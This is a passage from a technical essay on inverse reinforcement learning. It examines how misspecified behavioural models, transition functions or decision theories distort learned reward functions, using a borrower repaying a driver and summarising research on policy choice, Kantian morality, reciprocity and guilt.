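| One repayment and nine kinds of purchase | 0.26 |

The learned value of repaying is equally wrong in every row, and the distance falls only because repayment makes up less of the comparison. A learned reward function can therefore be fairly close to the true one overall and still reverse what a person wants in one kind of situation.

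Opposite values can also produce very similar behaviour. Suppose β is 1 and someone values each dollar at only 0.0001. She pays a $100 debt 49.75 per cent of the time. Someone who values each dollar at −0.0001 pays it 50.25 per cent of the time. In an environment with only this decision, their reward functions are at distance 1, although their payment rates differ by half a percentage point.

Skalse and Abate use the same idea to show that no continuous behavioural model, one in which small changes in reward cause small changes in behaviour, can guarantee a small error when the observed policy is slightly off. They acknowledge that their proof relies on reward functions close to zero, which few people are likely to have, and suggest that a learner could rule them out. Ruling them out would not help with Dana, because her behaviour is more than slightly off. With β at 0.05, the model predicts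 that she will pay 0.7 per cent of the time instead of 95 per cent.

### Mistakes about what acts lead to

A learner can also be wrong about the environment. Theorem 62 covers every behavioural model that is unaffected by S′-redistribution, which includes all three standard ones. If such a model has a wrong transition function, it isn't robust even by the weaker standard. Skalse and Abate also show that no limit below 0.5 on the distance between the learned and true rewards holds in general, however slight the mistake about the transition function.

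Suppose a commuter takes a shortcut that gets her to work on time 90 per cent of the time and late the other 10 per cent, and her choices depend only on the shortcut's average reward. If that average is 9, she might value arriving on time at 10 and arriving late at 0, or arriving on time at −990 and arriving late at 9,000. Both pairs of values give the same average, so an observer cannot tell from her choices which pair she holds.

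If the true chance of being late is 11 per cent, the average for the first pair of values barely changes, from 9 to 8.9, but the average for the second rises to 108.9. A third pair, 1,010 for arriving on time and −9,000 for arriving late, also averages 9 at the original odds but −91.1 at the new ones. So a change of one percentage point can make the same shortcut look very attractive or very unattractive, depending on which values the learner happened to pick.

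This ambiguity also affects learners whose models are entirely correct. Theorem 52 shows that when a reward function is learned in one environment and used in another where some act has different effects, behaviour in the old environment does not determine which policies are best in the new one. Theorem 53 shows that, whatever policy the learner observes, some of the reward functions that fit it are as far apart in the new environment as the distance measure allows. The assistants that accepted worthless lifts or sold a friend's secret went wrong because of a false value, but a learner with a correct model of choice can also carry over the wrong values.

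A wrong discount factor has similar effects. If the learner assumes a discount factor of γ₁ but the demonstrator's is γ₂, potential shaping that the learner takes to be harmless includes an extra reward of (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′). If γ₁ is 0.99, γ₂ is 0.98 and a state's potential is $1 million, the agent seems to gain $10,000 just for entering that state. Skalse and Abate find this sensitivity troubling because engineers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

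These examples use strange rewards, such as an enormous one for being late. A designer who allowed only plausible rewards would exclude many of these examples, so the theorems may overstate the danger for a particular application. Skalse and Abate discuss such restrictions and report that most of their analysis still holds when they generalise the framework to allow for them. They conclude that designers should be cautious when using IRL to find out what people want, and should check the learned rewards carefully.

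Theorem 62 applies to Dana only if we pretend that paying causes her lift, but Theorem 57 applies without this pretence. Dana behaves as though paying brought her a lift 90 per cent of the time and keeping the money brought her one only 10 per cent of the time. If we wrote these odds into a fictional transition function, the learner's transition function would count as wrong. But Dana has already had the lift when she pays in town, so the learner is right that paying costs her $100 and has no other effect on her. A policy chooser can pay without believing that paying causes the lift.

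### More hopeful results

The theorems require a guarantee that holds for every possible reward function. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2023) looked for conditions under which the error in the behavioural model limits the error in the learned reward. If those conditions usually held, designers could steadily improve the learned reward by improving their models of people.

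Hong and colleagues measure the error as the ordinary straight-line distance between two reward functions, and Skalse and Abate object to this measure. Multiplying every reward by 10 produces a large distance but changes no decision. A reward function that slightly rewards having money is very close to one that slightly penalizes it, even though the two lead to opposite decisions.

They also object to the assumption that a single reward function fits the data best. This assumption fails for Dana's payments, because a repayment bonus and a default penalty fit them equally well.

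Many of the results also require "strong log-concavity", which roughly means that the fit to the data must worsen at some minimum rate in every direction away from the best reward function. This prevents a small disturbance from moving the best fit very far. Skalse and Abate point out that Hong and colleagues leave open whether this condition holds in typical cases.

Even if all these conditions held, the bound would be little reassurance in Dana's case, because it only guarantees a small error in the reward when the error in the model is small. The model's error here is large, since it predicts that someone with Dana's values would pay less than once in 100 times, and she pays 95 times.

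In *Human Irrationality: Both Bad and Good for Reward Inference*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated demonstrators with many of the biases that psychologists have described. According to Skalse and Abate's summary, a wrong behavioural model could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the model became more accurate. This is encouraging for biases that psychologists can describe and measure, but less helpful when the designer doesn't know which bias to include. Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result shows that behaviour alone can't identify the right one.

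Theorems about the worst case and simulations of typical cases are compatible, since a model can usually do well and occasionally fail badly. Freedman and colleagues found this pattern when a robot was wrong about which options a person had. The robot did worst when the person's choice looked like a bad one. To a learner that assumes causal decision theory, paying always looks like the worse of Dana's two options, so this mistake may also lead to bad failures.

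### A demonstrator who is still learning

A person's choices may also mislead a learner because the person doesn't yet know what she likes. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the example of someone who tries many kinds of film before discovering that she prefers thrillers. A recommendation system that treated her early choices as well informed would misjudge her taste. The researchers study an observer who sees what such a person does but not the rewards she receives.

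They consider two kinds of demonstrator. A "no-regret" demonstrator may start badly, but her average shortfall compared with the best fixed policy shrinks towards zero. The other is Boltzmann-rational with respect to her current estimates of how good each act is, and those estimates approach the truth.

An observer can find a no-regret demonstrator's best act by guessing, at each step, that it is whatever the demonstrator did last time. If there is only one state and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from following these guesses is at most 1 plus the demonstrator's own total regret. With several states, the observer remembers the demonstrator's last act in each state, and the bound becomes the number of states plus the demonstrator's total regret.

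But no method can always recover how much she values the other acts. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that for any method of inferring her full reward function, there is some no-regret demonstrator for whom the total error grows in proportion to time. Once the film-watcher has settled on thrillers, for example, her choices don't show whether she finds comedies slightly worse or unbearable.

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator reveals more about her rewards, because she keeps choosing worse acts at rates that depend on their value. The observer can estimate each act's value from how often she has chosen it so far, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a guarantee for this method. The guarantee requires the observer to know β and to fix the overall level of the rewards, since adding a constant to all of them would not change her choices. They conjecture, but have not proved, that some method would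 also closely match her Boltzmann policy.

This work allows for people who are still learning how to get what they want, but Dana is not a beginner. An observer who holds her chance of a lift fixed would again value keeping the money at $900 per breakdown and paying at $810. By this measure her regret stays at $90 per breakdown, so she isn't a no-regret demonstrator. An observer can wait for a beginner's mistakes to become rarer with practice, but Dana has no reason to stop paying.

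### Demonstrations from several environments

Observing the same person in more than one environment is a more promising way to learn a reward that transfers to new environments. Earlier work showed that demonstrations from as few as two sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity that a single environment leaves. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorems about transfer, which concern a learner that has seen only one environment.

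In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose where to observe the demonstrator next. The learner first visits each available environment in turn. Once it has a rough estimate of the reward function, it works out which parts of the reward matter for acting well in each environment and which parts are still uncertain. It then requests a demonstration in the environment where the two overlap most.

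The guarantee applies when the reward is a weighted sum of known features and the demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for unpredictability, as in maximum causal entropy IRL. After the first phase, the upper bound on the worst loss across the available environments falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, and it does not grow with the number of environments. Some error may remain in environments the learner has never visited, because they can depend on parts of the reward that none of the visited environments reveals.

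Villin and colleagues tested the method in small simulated environments. In one experiment, the learner had ten environments, some similar and some very different, and received 100 demonstrations. The worst loss across 1,000 new environments was 0.136 for their method, 0.196 for visiting the environments in turn, and 0.244 for staying in one environment.

In another experiment, the learner could choose among 100 mazes. A version that skipped the first phase did as well after 20 demonstrations as a learner that visited the mazes in turn did after 100. It often chose mazes where walls blocked every goal. In those mazes the simulated demonstrator wandered at random, which showed that she had no preference among the places she could reach.

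For most of the paper, Villin and colleagues assume that the demonstrator's behaviour fits the model exactly. They also consider demonstrators who don't fit it, provided some reward function close to the true one explains their behaviour in every environment. For instance, a demonstrator might be slightly mistaken about her task. The learned reward then transfers about as well as she herself performs, apart from the usual error due to limited data. More demonstrations reduce that error but not the error due to her own shortfall.

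A wrong β has the same effect as scaling all the rewards. The error grows with the square of the mismatch, so a β that is 20 per cent off causes about four times as much error as one that is 10 per cent off. Skalse and Abate treat a wrong β as harmless, but they judge the learned reward by expected return alone. Villin and colleagues also count the bonus for unpredictability, and scaling the rewards changes that bonus's relative weight.

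The proof holds only if the two reward functions are very close. With the settings from Villin and colleagues' experiments, the parts that affect behaviour could differ by only about five millionths, on a scale where the whole reward function can have a size of 1. Such limits are often stricter than necessary, and the experiments needed a much shorter first phase than the proof requires. But Dana's case is well outside the limit. For a single repayment decision with β at 0.05, the limit is $10, and adding a $159 bonus to her true reward function changes the part that affects her choice by about $112.

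Observing Dana in more environments would also break the condition that one reward function explains her everywhere. Suppose she pays perceptive drivers in one environment but does not pay drivers who guess in another. If the learner's features do not include the kind of driver, no single reward function can produce both choices, and the poor fit would at least alert the designer to the problem. Adding the kind of driver to the features would hide the problem again, because the learner could then infer a bonus for paying perceptive drivers only.

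## Can a learner model people as choosing policies instead of single acts?

Every learner so far has scored Dana's payment by what it causes once she is in town, so it has had to explain the $100 she gives up by something in her values. A designer could instead change the behavioural model to assume that Dana chooses a whole policy, based on how well she would do if she had it. This requires a description of her situation in which the driver responds to her policy, and an ordinary MDP can't represent that response.

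### Environments that respond to a policy

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) defines a Newcomblike decision process as an MDP whose transition and reward functions take the agent's policy as an extra input. The next state and the reward can therefore depend on how likely the agent was to take each action, as well as on the action it took.

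Their main example is a self-driving car. Suppose its maker tests careful and aggressive driving on randomly chosen days, and other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is. Careful driving leads to fewer accidents and is only a little slower, so it looks better. Once many of these cars are on the road and known to be careful, other drivers start cutting them off, and journeys take much longer than the test suggested. The test measured the effect of driving carefully on a given day, which differs from the effect of being a car that always drives carefully.

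Bell and colleagues write Newcomb's problem in the same form. Let x be the probability that the agent takes one box. Taking one box gives 10 with probability x and otherwise nothing, while taking both gives 15 with probability x and otherwise 5. For any x, taking both boxes gives 5 more in expectation, but the expected reward of the policy is 5 + 5x, so the best policy is to always take one box. The equation that defines Q∗ fails here because, under it, the best policy never chooses an act that is worse than another.

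Dana's breakdown works the same way. If x is now the probability that she would pay in town, and the driver responds in proportion, her chance of a lift is 0.1 + 0.8x. Her expected gain is (0.1 + 0.8x)(1,000 − 100x) dollars, which rises from $100 when she never pays to $810 when she always does.

Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate a value for each act and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues prove that if such an algorithm keeps exploring and settles on a policy, the policy must be "ratifiable", meaning that every act it takes is best given that the agent has that policy. Paying is not ratifiable for Dana, because once she is in town, keeping the money is worth $100 more whatever her policy is. Such an algorithm with Dana's values could not settle on paying, and if it settled on keeping the money, it would do badly with perceptive drivers.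 To model Dana, a learner that computes act values internally therefore has to compare whole policies, not just add the driver's responses to its environment.

Policy choice can also hide how strongly someone prefers one act to another. In another of Bell and colleagues' examples, one act always earns 1 more than the alternative, but both earn less as the agent becomes more predictable, much as a footballer scores fewer penalties when goalkeepers know where she usually shoots. Under the best policy, the agent takes the better act only 50.5 per cent of the time. A standard Boltzmann learner with β = 1 would infer that the better act is worth only 0.02 more.

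Some research on the inverse problem covers objectives that depend on the whole policy. Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek (2024), in *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory*, consider a ship's captain who most wants to reach port A but makes mistakes under strain. The route to A crosses dangerous water, so the captain sails for port B. Standard IRL excludes the captain's true rewards even with unlimited data, because a perfect sailor with those rewards would go to A.

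To find rewards that do fit, Çelikok and colleagues treat the captain as one member of a large population and ask whether anyone could do better by deviating while the population behaves as before. A similar test would reject Dana's true values, because she could do better by keeping her $100 if the driver's behaviour were held fixed. The learner has to let the driver's response change with each policy it considers.

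### What a policy chooser's payments reveal

The new behavioural model keeps the Boltzmann rule but applies it to policies:

P(π) is proportional to exp(β J(π)),

where J(π) is the expected return of policy π, counting how others respond to it. For Dana, J is $810 for paying and $100 for keeping the money. With β at 0.05 per dollar, she almost certainly chooses to pay, and money alone explains why.

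If the learner again multiplies money by an unknown weight w, Dana's payment is now evidence that w is positive, whereas the act-by-act model required w to be zero or negative. The policy model also explains why Dana pays some drivers and not others, even though her values stay the same. If a driver asks for $400, a policy of paying is $440 better than refusing when he predicts her choice correctly 90 per cent of the time, but $40 worse when he does so 60 per cent of the time. The model predicts that she will refuse the less accurate driver about 88 per cent of the time.

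The designer still has to model the noise correctly. Dana forgets to pay 5 per cent of the time, but under the formula the probability that she chooses to keep the money is less than one in a quadrillion. If the learner could explain these lapses only by adding a reward b for repaying, 710 + 0.9b would have to equal about 59, so b would be about −$723. The learner would wrongly conclude that Dana hates repaying, even though it had the right model of how she makes decisions.

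To avoid this, the model needs a separate slip rate. Dana first chooses a policy, with β measuring how carefully she chooses, and then fails to make a planned payment 5 per cent of the time.

### Comparing policy choice with a repayment bonus

A learner can compare the two explanations by how probable each makes the behaviour it observes. When Dana pays a perceptive driver, the two probabilities are nearly equal. The $159 bonus predicts payment 95 per cent of the time, and policy choice without slips predicts it almost always, so one payment favours policy choice by a factor of only 1.05, and ten in a row by a factor of 1.67. If policy choice includes the slip rate, both explanations predict payment 95 per cent of the time, so these payments don't favour either.

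A driver who helps everyone provides much better evidence. Suppose he asks Dana to promise $100, but she knows he will give her the lift whether or not she would pay. Paying is then worth $900 and keeping the money is worth $1,000, so a policy chooser keeps the money more than 99 per cent of the time. Someone with the bonus keeps the money 5 per cent of the time. One refusal therefore favours policy choice by about 20 to 1, and one payment favours the bonus by about 150 to 1.

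A designer might start out 99 per cent sure that Dana values repaying. One refusal would reduce the odds to about 5 to 1 in favour of that explanation, and a second would make them about 4 to 1 in favour of policy choice. These figures treat the refusals as independent. If Dana turned both drivers down because they were rude, the second refusal would add little evidence.

The driver who helps everyone is also useful because the policy model and the act-by-act model give the same result for him. If Dana attached a reward b to repaying, a policy of paying him would be worth V − c + b and a policy of keeping the money would be worth V. The difference is b − c, which is also what the act-by-act model calculates in town. The learner can therefore estimate b from unconditional lenders without knowing how Dana makes decisions, and then use her payments to perceptive lenders to infer how she makes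 them.

This procedure fails if Dana follows one habit with all drivers, because the learner would then infer a bonus again.

### Kind drivers and perceptive machines

If Dana refuses to pay a driver who helps everyone, her refusal is evidence against a general bonus for repaying, but not always against reciprocity. She may feel she owes him nothing if he helps everyone because his employer insists. A driver who helps everyone out of kindness is a better test, because he has done her a favour that did not depend on her policy.

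In the table, the reciprocator values returning a favour at $159, but only if someone chose to do her the favour. Dana has made a promise in every case, β is 0.05, and the policy chooser forgets 5 per cent of her intended payments.

| Who provides the lift | Chance that someone with a general bonus pays | Chance that a reciprocator pays | Chance that a policy chooser pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driver who chooses to help people he expects to pay | 95% | 95% | 95% |
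| A kind driver who helps everyone | 95% | 95% | Under 1% |
| A driver whose employer makes him help everyone | 95% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| A driverless taxi that accepts people it expects to pay | 95% | Under 1% | 95% |

Reciprocity and policy choice predict different behaviour towards the kind driver, and the predictions swap for the driverless taxi. Real reciprocators may not fit these predictions as neatly, since a favour that someone does for everybody may seem less personal, and some people thank machines.

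A laboratory version could use the payoffs from Cox and Deck's trust game, with a computer as the first mover. The computer would predict each person's choice from an earlier questionnaire, and the experimenter would tell people how accurate its predictions were. With those payoffs, cooperating is the better policy only if the computer predicts correctly more than two-thirds of the time. A policy chooser who believed the stated accuracy would cooperate if it were 90 per cent but not if it were 60 per cent. The accuracy would make no difference to someone who cared about how the money was divided. It would also make no difference to someone who repaid kindness, because the computer's move is not an act of kindness at either level of accuracy.

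### Homo moralis

Economists have already estimated a model that looks much like policy choice. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, asked which preferences evolution would favour if nobody could observe anyone else's. They found that a mixture of selfishness and morality is stable. If a person uses strategy x and her partner uses y, her utility is

(1 − κ) · π(x, y) + κ · π(x, x),

where π is her own material payoff and κ, between 0 and 1, is her degree of morality. The second term is what she would get if her partner did as she does. In games with many players, *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) has her imagine that each of the others switches to her strategy with probability κ.

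Dana gains from being a payer because the driver can tell that she is one. In Alger and Weibull's theory, people don't know each other's dispositions, and morality survives because similar people tend to meet. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) notes that evolution favours a κ of zero if people meet at random.

Van Leeuwen and Alger (2023), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, measured κ in 136 people at Tilburg University. Each person played 18 short games: six prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moves first, six trust games, and six ultimatum games, in which one player proposes a division and the other can refuse it. Participants chose what they would do in both roles and stated what they expected others to do. They earned money based on their choices in one game and the accuracy of their beliefs in another.

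The design had to separate morality from altruism. In an earlier version of the paper, van Leeuwen and Alger (2021) show that simple giving can't separate the two. If the experimenter multiplies every gift, an altruist and a person with a high κ both give everything once the multiplier is large enough. A trust game can separate them. If a first mover is sure that her partner would keep the money, a larger payoff for sharing makes no difference to an altruist, because she expects her partner not to share. It does matter to someone with a positive κ who would share in her partner's place, because she imagines her partner doing the same.

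Van Leeuwen and Alger fitted each person's choices with a logit model over whole strategies, which has the same mathematical form as the Boltzmann rule. The utility function included κ and parameters for two attitudes to inequality. The table covers 112 people and leaves out another 24 who each had at least one implausibly large estimate.

| Estimate | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike of having less than the partner | 0.11 | 0.16 | −0.19 to 1.06 |
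| Dislike of having more than the partner | 0.18 | 0.15 | −1.55 to 1.08 |
| Degree of morality, κ | 0.10 | 0.13 | −0.16 to 0.72 |

When people were sorted into two or three types, every type had some Kantian concern. Adding reciprocity to the model changed the estimated attitudes to inequality but left κ almost the same. The 2021 version described one type as liking to be ahead, while the 2023 version describes it as disliking being behind, so the attitudes to inequality seem less settled than κ.

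The median person's κ of 0.10 is too small to explain, by itself, giving back in one of the trust games. Both players got 30 points if the first mover declined to trust. If the first mover trusted, the second mover could give something back, leaving both with 70, or keep 80 and leave the first mover 20. About half of second movers gave something back. Someone who would trust others, and who has no motives besides her own payoff and the one κ measures, would give back only with a κ of at least 0.2 if she is sure that her partner will trust her, or about 0.12 if she thinks the chance of that is 54 per cent, which was the average belief.

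In another game, giving back left both players with 50 instead of 80 and 20. The total is 100 either way, so a person who is equally likely to play either role gains nothing on average if everyone gives back. A Kantian concern is therefore no reason to do it, yet 27 per cent did. Dana's payment likewise only moves $100 from her to the driver, so a homo moralis would need another motive to pay for a lift, even though it has a reason to give lifts to strangers.

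A policy chooser and homo moralis can therefore act in opposite ways. Suppose a second mover has a κ of 0.3 and, as in van Leeuwen and Alger's model, her belief about her partner does not depend on her own strategy. She gives back in the game with 70 points each, even to a partner who knows nothing about her, but keeps the money in the game with 50 each. A policy chooser who wants only points keeps the money in the first game if her partner knows nothing about her, because keeping it earns 55 on average and giving back earns 50. In the second game, she gives back if her partner is right about her 90 per cent of the time, because giving back earns 48 and keeping the money earns 35.

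A designer could turn van Leeuwen and Alger's model into one of policy choice by letting the partner's expected behaviour change with each strategy. The two models may already be hard to tell apart for people who think that others reason as they do. *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024) observes that a Kantian concern has much the same mathematical effect as a false belief that one's own act influences the other player's. Van Leeuwen and Alger allowed for what people expected their partners to do, but a single stated expectation doesn't show what a person thinks her partner would have done had she chosen differently. Some of the estimated κ could therefore reflect a belief that the partner would also have chosen differently.

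### Why simplicity can't choose the decision rule

All these comparisons begin with a short list of possible explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the list can't come from behaviour alone, because any reward function fits any behaviour if the "planner" (their name for the behavioural model) ignores the reward function and always produces that behaviour.

One might hope that the simplest pair of planner and reward function would be the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. In any reasonable programming language, three absurd pairs are about as simple as anything else that fits. Applied to Dana, they are:

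- She values nothing, and her planner just produces her usual behaviour.
- She values doing exactly what she does at each moment, and always takes the act with the highest immediate reward.
- She hates doing exactly what she does, and always takes the act with the lowest immediate reward.

These pairs are simple because any pair that fits must already contain enough information to generate Dana's policy, and a few more lines of code turn that policy into one of the three. Reversing both a planner and its reward function takes just as little code. A model in which Dana hates money and chooses the worst policy by that standard is therefore almost as simple as one in which Dana wants money and chooses the best policy.

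The same trick can make policy choice look like a value. Suppose a reward function gives Dana a bonus for paying, but only when a policy of paying would earn her more money. She would then pay perceptive drivers and refuse to pay unconditional ones, even if she plans act by act. The program has to include the policy calculation either way, so a preference for simpler programs gives little reason to put it in the planner instead of the reward function.

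Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation most people would accept is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify exactly how strong each human bias is. This is a conjecture, and their argument for it is mostly qualitative.

They propose adding "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A learner can't get these assumptions from observation, but people often agree about what others want, so people must share some of them. If the learner assumes that Dana likes money and that she chooses either acts or policies, her refusals become informative. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, build a general method on this compromise, in which the designer fixes some parts of the model of a decision-maker and learns the rest from behaviour.

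Another kind of evidence is how a person reaches her decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Her cards are very strong, but Bob is behaving as though his are stronger, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and believe, from the odds, that she will win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe, from his behavior, that he has the better hand. These opposite motives lead to the same call. If we could see that she estimated her chances from the cards and called because they were good, we would conclude that she wanted the money.

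Similarly, if Dana considered how well the driver could read her before deciding to pay, that would be evidence that she was choosing a policy. But Armstrong and Mindermann warn that an observer must know what the parts of a person's calculation stand for, which is much harder to work out for a brain than for a program with labelled variables.

### Six proposed repairs

*Problems integrating decision theory and inverse reinforcement learning* lists six ways to correct a learner that misreads a one-boxer, and its author doubts all of them. One is to point out that one-boxers end up richer. This is true, but it compares two kinds of person, while the learner compares two acts. Another is to learn only from simple choices, which the author fears may not reveal the full complexity of what people value. Simple debts to unconditional lenders would be enough in Dana's case, but the worry is more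 serious for values such as loyalty, which may matter mostly when people are judging one another.

The learner could also average over many situations, but the author thinks this would work only if problems like Newcomb's did not dominate. Even then, Dana's purchases diluted the error about repaying but did not correct it. Using the person's own internal evaluations seems circular to the author, because they are so close to the values the learner is trying to find.

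The remaining two repairs resemble the policy model. The learner could work out which decision theory the person uses, but the author replies that this is a hard problem in itself. Or the learner could ask what the person gains by becoming a one-boxer instead of what she gains by taking one box. The author replies that this assumes functional decision theory, which gives wrong answers about everyone who doesn't follow it.

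That objection is decisive against a learner that assumes policy choice from the start. It is weaker against one that treats policy choice as a hypothesis and tests it against refusals and payments. However, a person who knew a learner was watching might change her behaviour, which would spoil the comparison.

### Assuming policy choice in someone who values repaying

Suppose Dana values repaying at $159 and chooses act by act, so the standard learner is right about her. Her designer instead assumes she chooses policies and sometimes forgets to pay. If the data contains only perceptive drivers, any value of b above about −$687 predicts that she will choose the paying policy at least 99 per cent of the time. The designer therefore can't tell from her payments whether she likes or dislikes repaying. A designer who prefers simple reward functions would set b to zero and so leave out something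 she cares about.

If the drivers guessed at random, the learner would find that she values repaying but could get the amount wrong. A policy chooser decides at the roadside, where she has only a 50 per cent chance of owing the money, so her policies differ in expected value by just 0.5 × (b − $100). If the learner leaves out the slip rate and attributes all her lapses to β, it must infer a bonus b of about $218 to explain why she pays 95 per cent of the time. It would arrive at the correct $159 only if the drivers helped everyone.

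If a driver who helps everyone asked for $100, an assistant that had deleted the bonus would keep Dana's money, even though paying him would have been better by $59 by her own values. The standard learner makes the opposite mistake in the same situation and pays the driver, which costs the original Dana $100.

To minimize the expected value of these losses, an assistant that is unsure whether Dana values repaying should pay the driver when the probability that she does is above 100/159, or about 63 per cent. If it starts from even odds, it would keep the money. After seeing Dana pay one such driver, it would put the probability above 99 per cent and pay the next one.

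## Can promises, norms or hidden incentives explain repayment better?

The policy model explains Dana's payments by changing the assumption about how she decides. A designer could instead keep the assumption that she chooses act by act and attribute different beliefs or motives to her. She might expect to meet the driver again, feel guilty about disappointing him, follow a rule about keeping agreements, or want to be trusted. These explanations predict different patterns in whom she will pay, so data on her payments could distinguish them.

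### The chance of meeting the driver again

The designer assumed that Dana would never see the driver again, but Dana may be less sure. Suppose she thinks there is a chance q that she will need him again, and that he would then remember the unpaid debt and refuse to help, which would cost her L. In town, her options are worth

Q∗(pay) = −c and Q∗(keep) = −qL.

She pays if qL is above $100. Another $1,000 lift would be worth $900 to her after she paid $100 for it, so if L is $900, she pays when q is above about 11 per cent. If the driver is a neighbour who could give her such a lift every month for a year, L is $10,800 and she pays when q is above about 0.9 per cent.

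In this version, Dana chooses exactly as standard IRL assumes and still cares only about money. The learner's mistake is to set q to zero, which rules out a second meeting. With β at 0.05, a repayment rate of 95 per cent implies that qL is $159. The learner has to explain the same payments by a $159 penalty for defaulting.

Letting the learner estimate q isn't enough, because a fear of losing $159 and a dislike of defaulting worth $159 produce identical payments. The designer could ask Dana to bet on whether she will meet the driver again, or observe what she does when a driver is about to emigrate. Observing larger debts would also help. For fear of loss to explain why she repays $800 as reliably as $100, qL would have to be $859, so with L at $900 she would have to be 95 per cent sure of needing the same driver again.

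An assistant with the correct q and L would decline worthless lifts and accept a driver's offer to forgive a debt. Unlike an assistant with a repayment bonus, it would also have a reason to keep the friend's secret if the friend might find out that Dana had sold it.

### Generosity towards people one will never meet again

Some people pay even when a second meeting is very unlikely. *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive* gives the example of a traveller who tips a waiter in a foreign restaurant she never plans to revisit. In *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) used simulations to ask whether such behaviour could evolve from ordinary reciprocity.

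Each simulation ran for 10,000 generations with a population of 500 agents. The agents met in pairs, earned payoffs, reproduced in proportion to those payoffs, and died. In each round, an agent could give up 1 unit of payoff to provide its partner with a larger benefit. Some pairs met once and others met repeatedly. Each agent received only an imperfect clue about which kind of pair it was in, then chose either to defect in every round or to play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move.

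In the first set of simulations, agents formed the most accurate beliefs the clues allowed, but their willingness to cooperate could evolve. At the start, agents that believed an encounter was one-off almost never cooperated. In one typical case, half the pairs met only once, the benefit was 3, and agents that believed an encounter was one-off were wrong 16 per cent of the time. These agents evolved to cooperate 87 per cent of the time when repeated encounters lasted five rounds on average, and 96 per cent of the time when they lasted ten.

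The payoffs explain why. Over ten rounds, two cooperators earn 20 each, while an agent that defects against tit-for-tat earns 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards. An agent therefore loses 17 by wrongly defecting over ten rounds, but only 1 by wrongly cooperating in a single round. If the partner plays tit-for-tat, cooperating gains 0.16 × 17 − 0.84 × 1, or about 1.9 on average, even though the encounter will probably last only one round.

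In the second set of simulations, Delton and colleagues fixed the agents' motives and let the amount of evidence they needed to form a belief evolve. Agents always cooperated if they believed they would meet again and always defected if they believed they wouldn't. With similar payoffs, they came to need so much evidence before believing an encounter was a one-off that they cooperated in about 60 per cent of actual one-off encounters.

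An inverse reinforcement learner should treat these two kinds of agent differently. Those with evolved beliefs want only the payoffs and overestimate the chance of another meeting, so a learner that infers they value cooperation itself is mistaken. The others may have something closer to a real motive to cooperate, but by the calculation above they don't need one while a 16 per cent chance of meeting again remains. The difference would show only if they still cooperated when that chance dropped to zero.

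Asking people whether they expect another meeting may not reveal which kind they are. Delton and colleagues argue that what someone tells an experimenter can differ from the assessment that guides her behaviour. They note that telling people they are anonymous often fails to make them more selfish, while procedures that make anonymity obvious do reduce generosity, and pictures of eyes increase it. But fear of being found out probably isn't the whole explanation, given what receivers returned in Cox's anonymous experiment.

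Zefferman (2013), in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, objected that the simulated agents had only two strategies. He reran the model with other strategies and found that cooperation in single encounters could almost disappear. Earlier theory shows how this can happen. A more forgiving strategy, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, can spread at the expense of tit-for-tat when some agents defect on the first move and then copy their partners. Those first-move defectors can then exploit the forgiving agents and take over.

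In reply, Delton and Krasnow (2014), in *An independent replication that the evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty explains*, argued that these results fit their model. With Zefferman's mix of strategies, defecting first is best even in a relationship that is certain to last, so a player loses nothing by mistaking a long relationship for a single encounter. Their model was meant to show what uncertainty adds once reciprocity exists, not to explain how reciprocity began.

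The reply is fair, but it makes the explanation depend on cooperation already being beneficial in long relationships. Later work also questions how often it is. Zimmermann and Efferson (2017) call the effect fragile in *One-shot reciprocity under error management is unbiased and fragile*, and *Super-additive cooperation* reports that repeated interaction alone does not reliably support cooperation when people can choose how much to give. Whatever its evolutionary origin, a belief that Dana might meet the driver again would still make the payment a causal investment. The dispute over the simulations leaves open how common such beliefs are.

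### Guilt about disappointing someone

A borrower who is certain that she will never meet the driver again may still dislike letting him down. Charness and Dufwenberg explained the effect of promises this way. Battigalli and Dufwenberg, in *Guilt in Games* (2007), gave the idea a formula. With one other person involved, it is

U = m − θ · max(0, E − r),

where m is the borrower's own money, E is what the other person expected to receive, r is what he received, and θ measures how much she minds each dollar of his disappointment. She doesn't observe E, so she has to act on her belief about what he believes.

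Suppose Dana thinks the driver was 90 per cent confident of getting $100, so that E is $90. Keeping the money then gives her guilt equivalent to losing $90θ, so she pays if θ is above about 1.11. A Boltzmann learner with β at 0.05 would have to infer a θ of about 1.77 to explain her paying 95 per cent of the time. If she thought the driver had been only 40 per cent confident, a θ of 1.77 would give her about $71 of guilt, and she would usually keep the money.

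The formula also predicts that Dana will pay only $90 if she can hand over any amount she likes, because each dollar up to $90 removes $1.77 of guilt and the last $10 removes none. Someone who wanted to keep her word would pay the full $100.

To estimate θ, the learner needs data on the drivers' expectations as well as Dana's payments. An experimenter could tell Dana how confident each driver had been and see whether she pays the confident ones more often. Asking her to guess their confidence is less reliable, because a person who means to pay may assume that the driver expects her to. Vanberg's experiment with switched partners is evidence against guilt as the main reason people keep promises.

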